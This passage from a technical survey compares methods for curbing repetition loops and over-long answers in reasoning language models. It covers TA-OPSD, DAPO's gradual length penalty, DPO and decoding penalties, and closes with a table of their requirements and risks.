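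The average length hardly changed, from 5,219 to 5,198 tokens, and was still more than twice the roughly 2,400 tokens the model wrote before either kind of training. The average doesn't show the improvements among the shortest and longest answers. On one of the tests, short wrong answers to problems the teacher could solve fell from 46 to 11 of 360.

TA-OPSD also beat OPSD in larger models, by 3.7 points at 4 billion parameters and 1.3 points at 8 billion. Taking the repeated passages from an OPSD-trained model instead reduced the share of outputs that reached the length limit to 3.5% in the smallest model, another sign that a model's current loops make good training data. The comparisons include SFT and reinforcement learning but not DPO. A useful test would run DPO with the same loops as the rejected responses and correct solutions as the chosen ones.

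### Length penalties in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each prompt, a program scores them, and training raises the probability of the better ones. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system for reasoning models, includes a penalty that begins gradually:

$$R_{\text{length}}(y)=\begin{cases}0 & |y|\le 16{,}384\\[4pt] \dfrac{16{,}384-|y|}{4{,}096} & 16{,}384<|y|\le 20{,}480\\[6pt] -1 & |y|>20{,}480\end{cases}$$

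Before the length penalty, a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores −1. With the penalty, a correct answer of 18,432 tokens scores 0.5, and one that just fits within the limit scores 0. Both scores are higher than that of a short wrong answer, so the reward does not favor quick guesses.

The gradual penalty is meant to avoid punishing sound reasoning just because it exceeds the length limit. The full system raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 by 20 points. Nine of those points came from leaving truncated answers out of the loss and adding the gradual penalty. The techniques were added one after another, so the effect of each may depend on the order.

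The penalty does not always help. In *VL Norm* (2025), it produced the shortest answers on a number puzzle and limited performance, while ignoring truncated answers produced the longest. *ReSPO* (2026) still applies the same kind of penalty, starting at 4,096 tokens and reaching −1 at the response limit. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), removing a length penalty made answers grow out of control, but under a simpler reward that also had no length penalty, answers shrank to almost nothing.

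A reward can also directly target a model's failure to stop. *Ring-Zero* (2026) reports that a trillion-parameter model added endless garbled text after its answers during training. A stricter format rule requiring EOS immediately after the answer's closing tag prevented this. Rewarding an exact length is riskier because a model can reach the target by repeating itself, as *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) warns.

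Reinforcement learning scores the model's current answers, so new loops can lower the reward as soon as they appear, whereas a fixed set of DPO pairs covers only the faults it contains. The drawback is that generating the answers takes a lot of computation. Each round of DAPO's training used 512 prompts with 16 responses each, or 8,192 responses. DPO needs much less computation when a developer already has suitable pairs, and it can also be used for tasks whose answers a program cannot score.

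### Choosing between them

Few tests have compared other methods directly with DPO. In Kimi Team's test, reinforcement learning was better than DPO at shortening correct answers, but the test did not measure loops. Wang and colleagues tested presence penalties, beam search and DPO on the same application, but in separate experiments. The tests of DRY, unlikelihood training, DITTO, TA-OPSD and DAPO described above did not include DPO, so they do not show whether these methods reduce repetition more than DPO does.

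| Remedy | Access to weights | Data needed | Model's probabilities change | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence, frequency or repetition penalty | No | None | No | Damaged wording, code or formatting |
| DRY | No | None | No | Lower accuracy, and missed loops of short lines |
| Beam search with early stopping | No | None | No | High memory use, and repetition in open-ended text |
| Loop detection with a retry | No | None | No | Repeated failure on the same prompts |
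| Unlikelihood training | Yes | Ordinary text or the model's own loops | Yes | Loss of useful repetition, or irrelevant text |
| DITTO | Yes | Ordinary text that a program repeats | Yes | No direct training in when to stop |
| TA-OPSD | Yes | Problems with solutions, and the model's own loops | Yes | Unknown results outside mathematics |
| Reinforcement learning with a length penalty | Yes | Prompts and a way to score answers | Yes | Reasoning that ends too soon, and high training cost |
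| DPO | Yes | Preference pairs | Yes | Early stopping, or new kinds of rambling |
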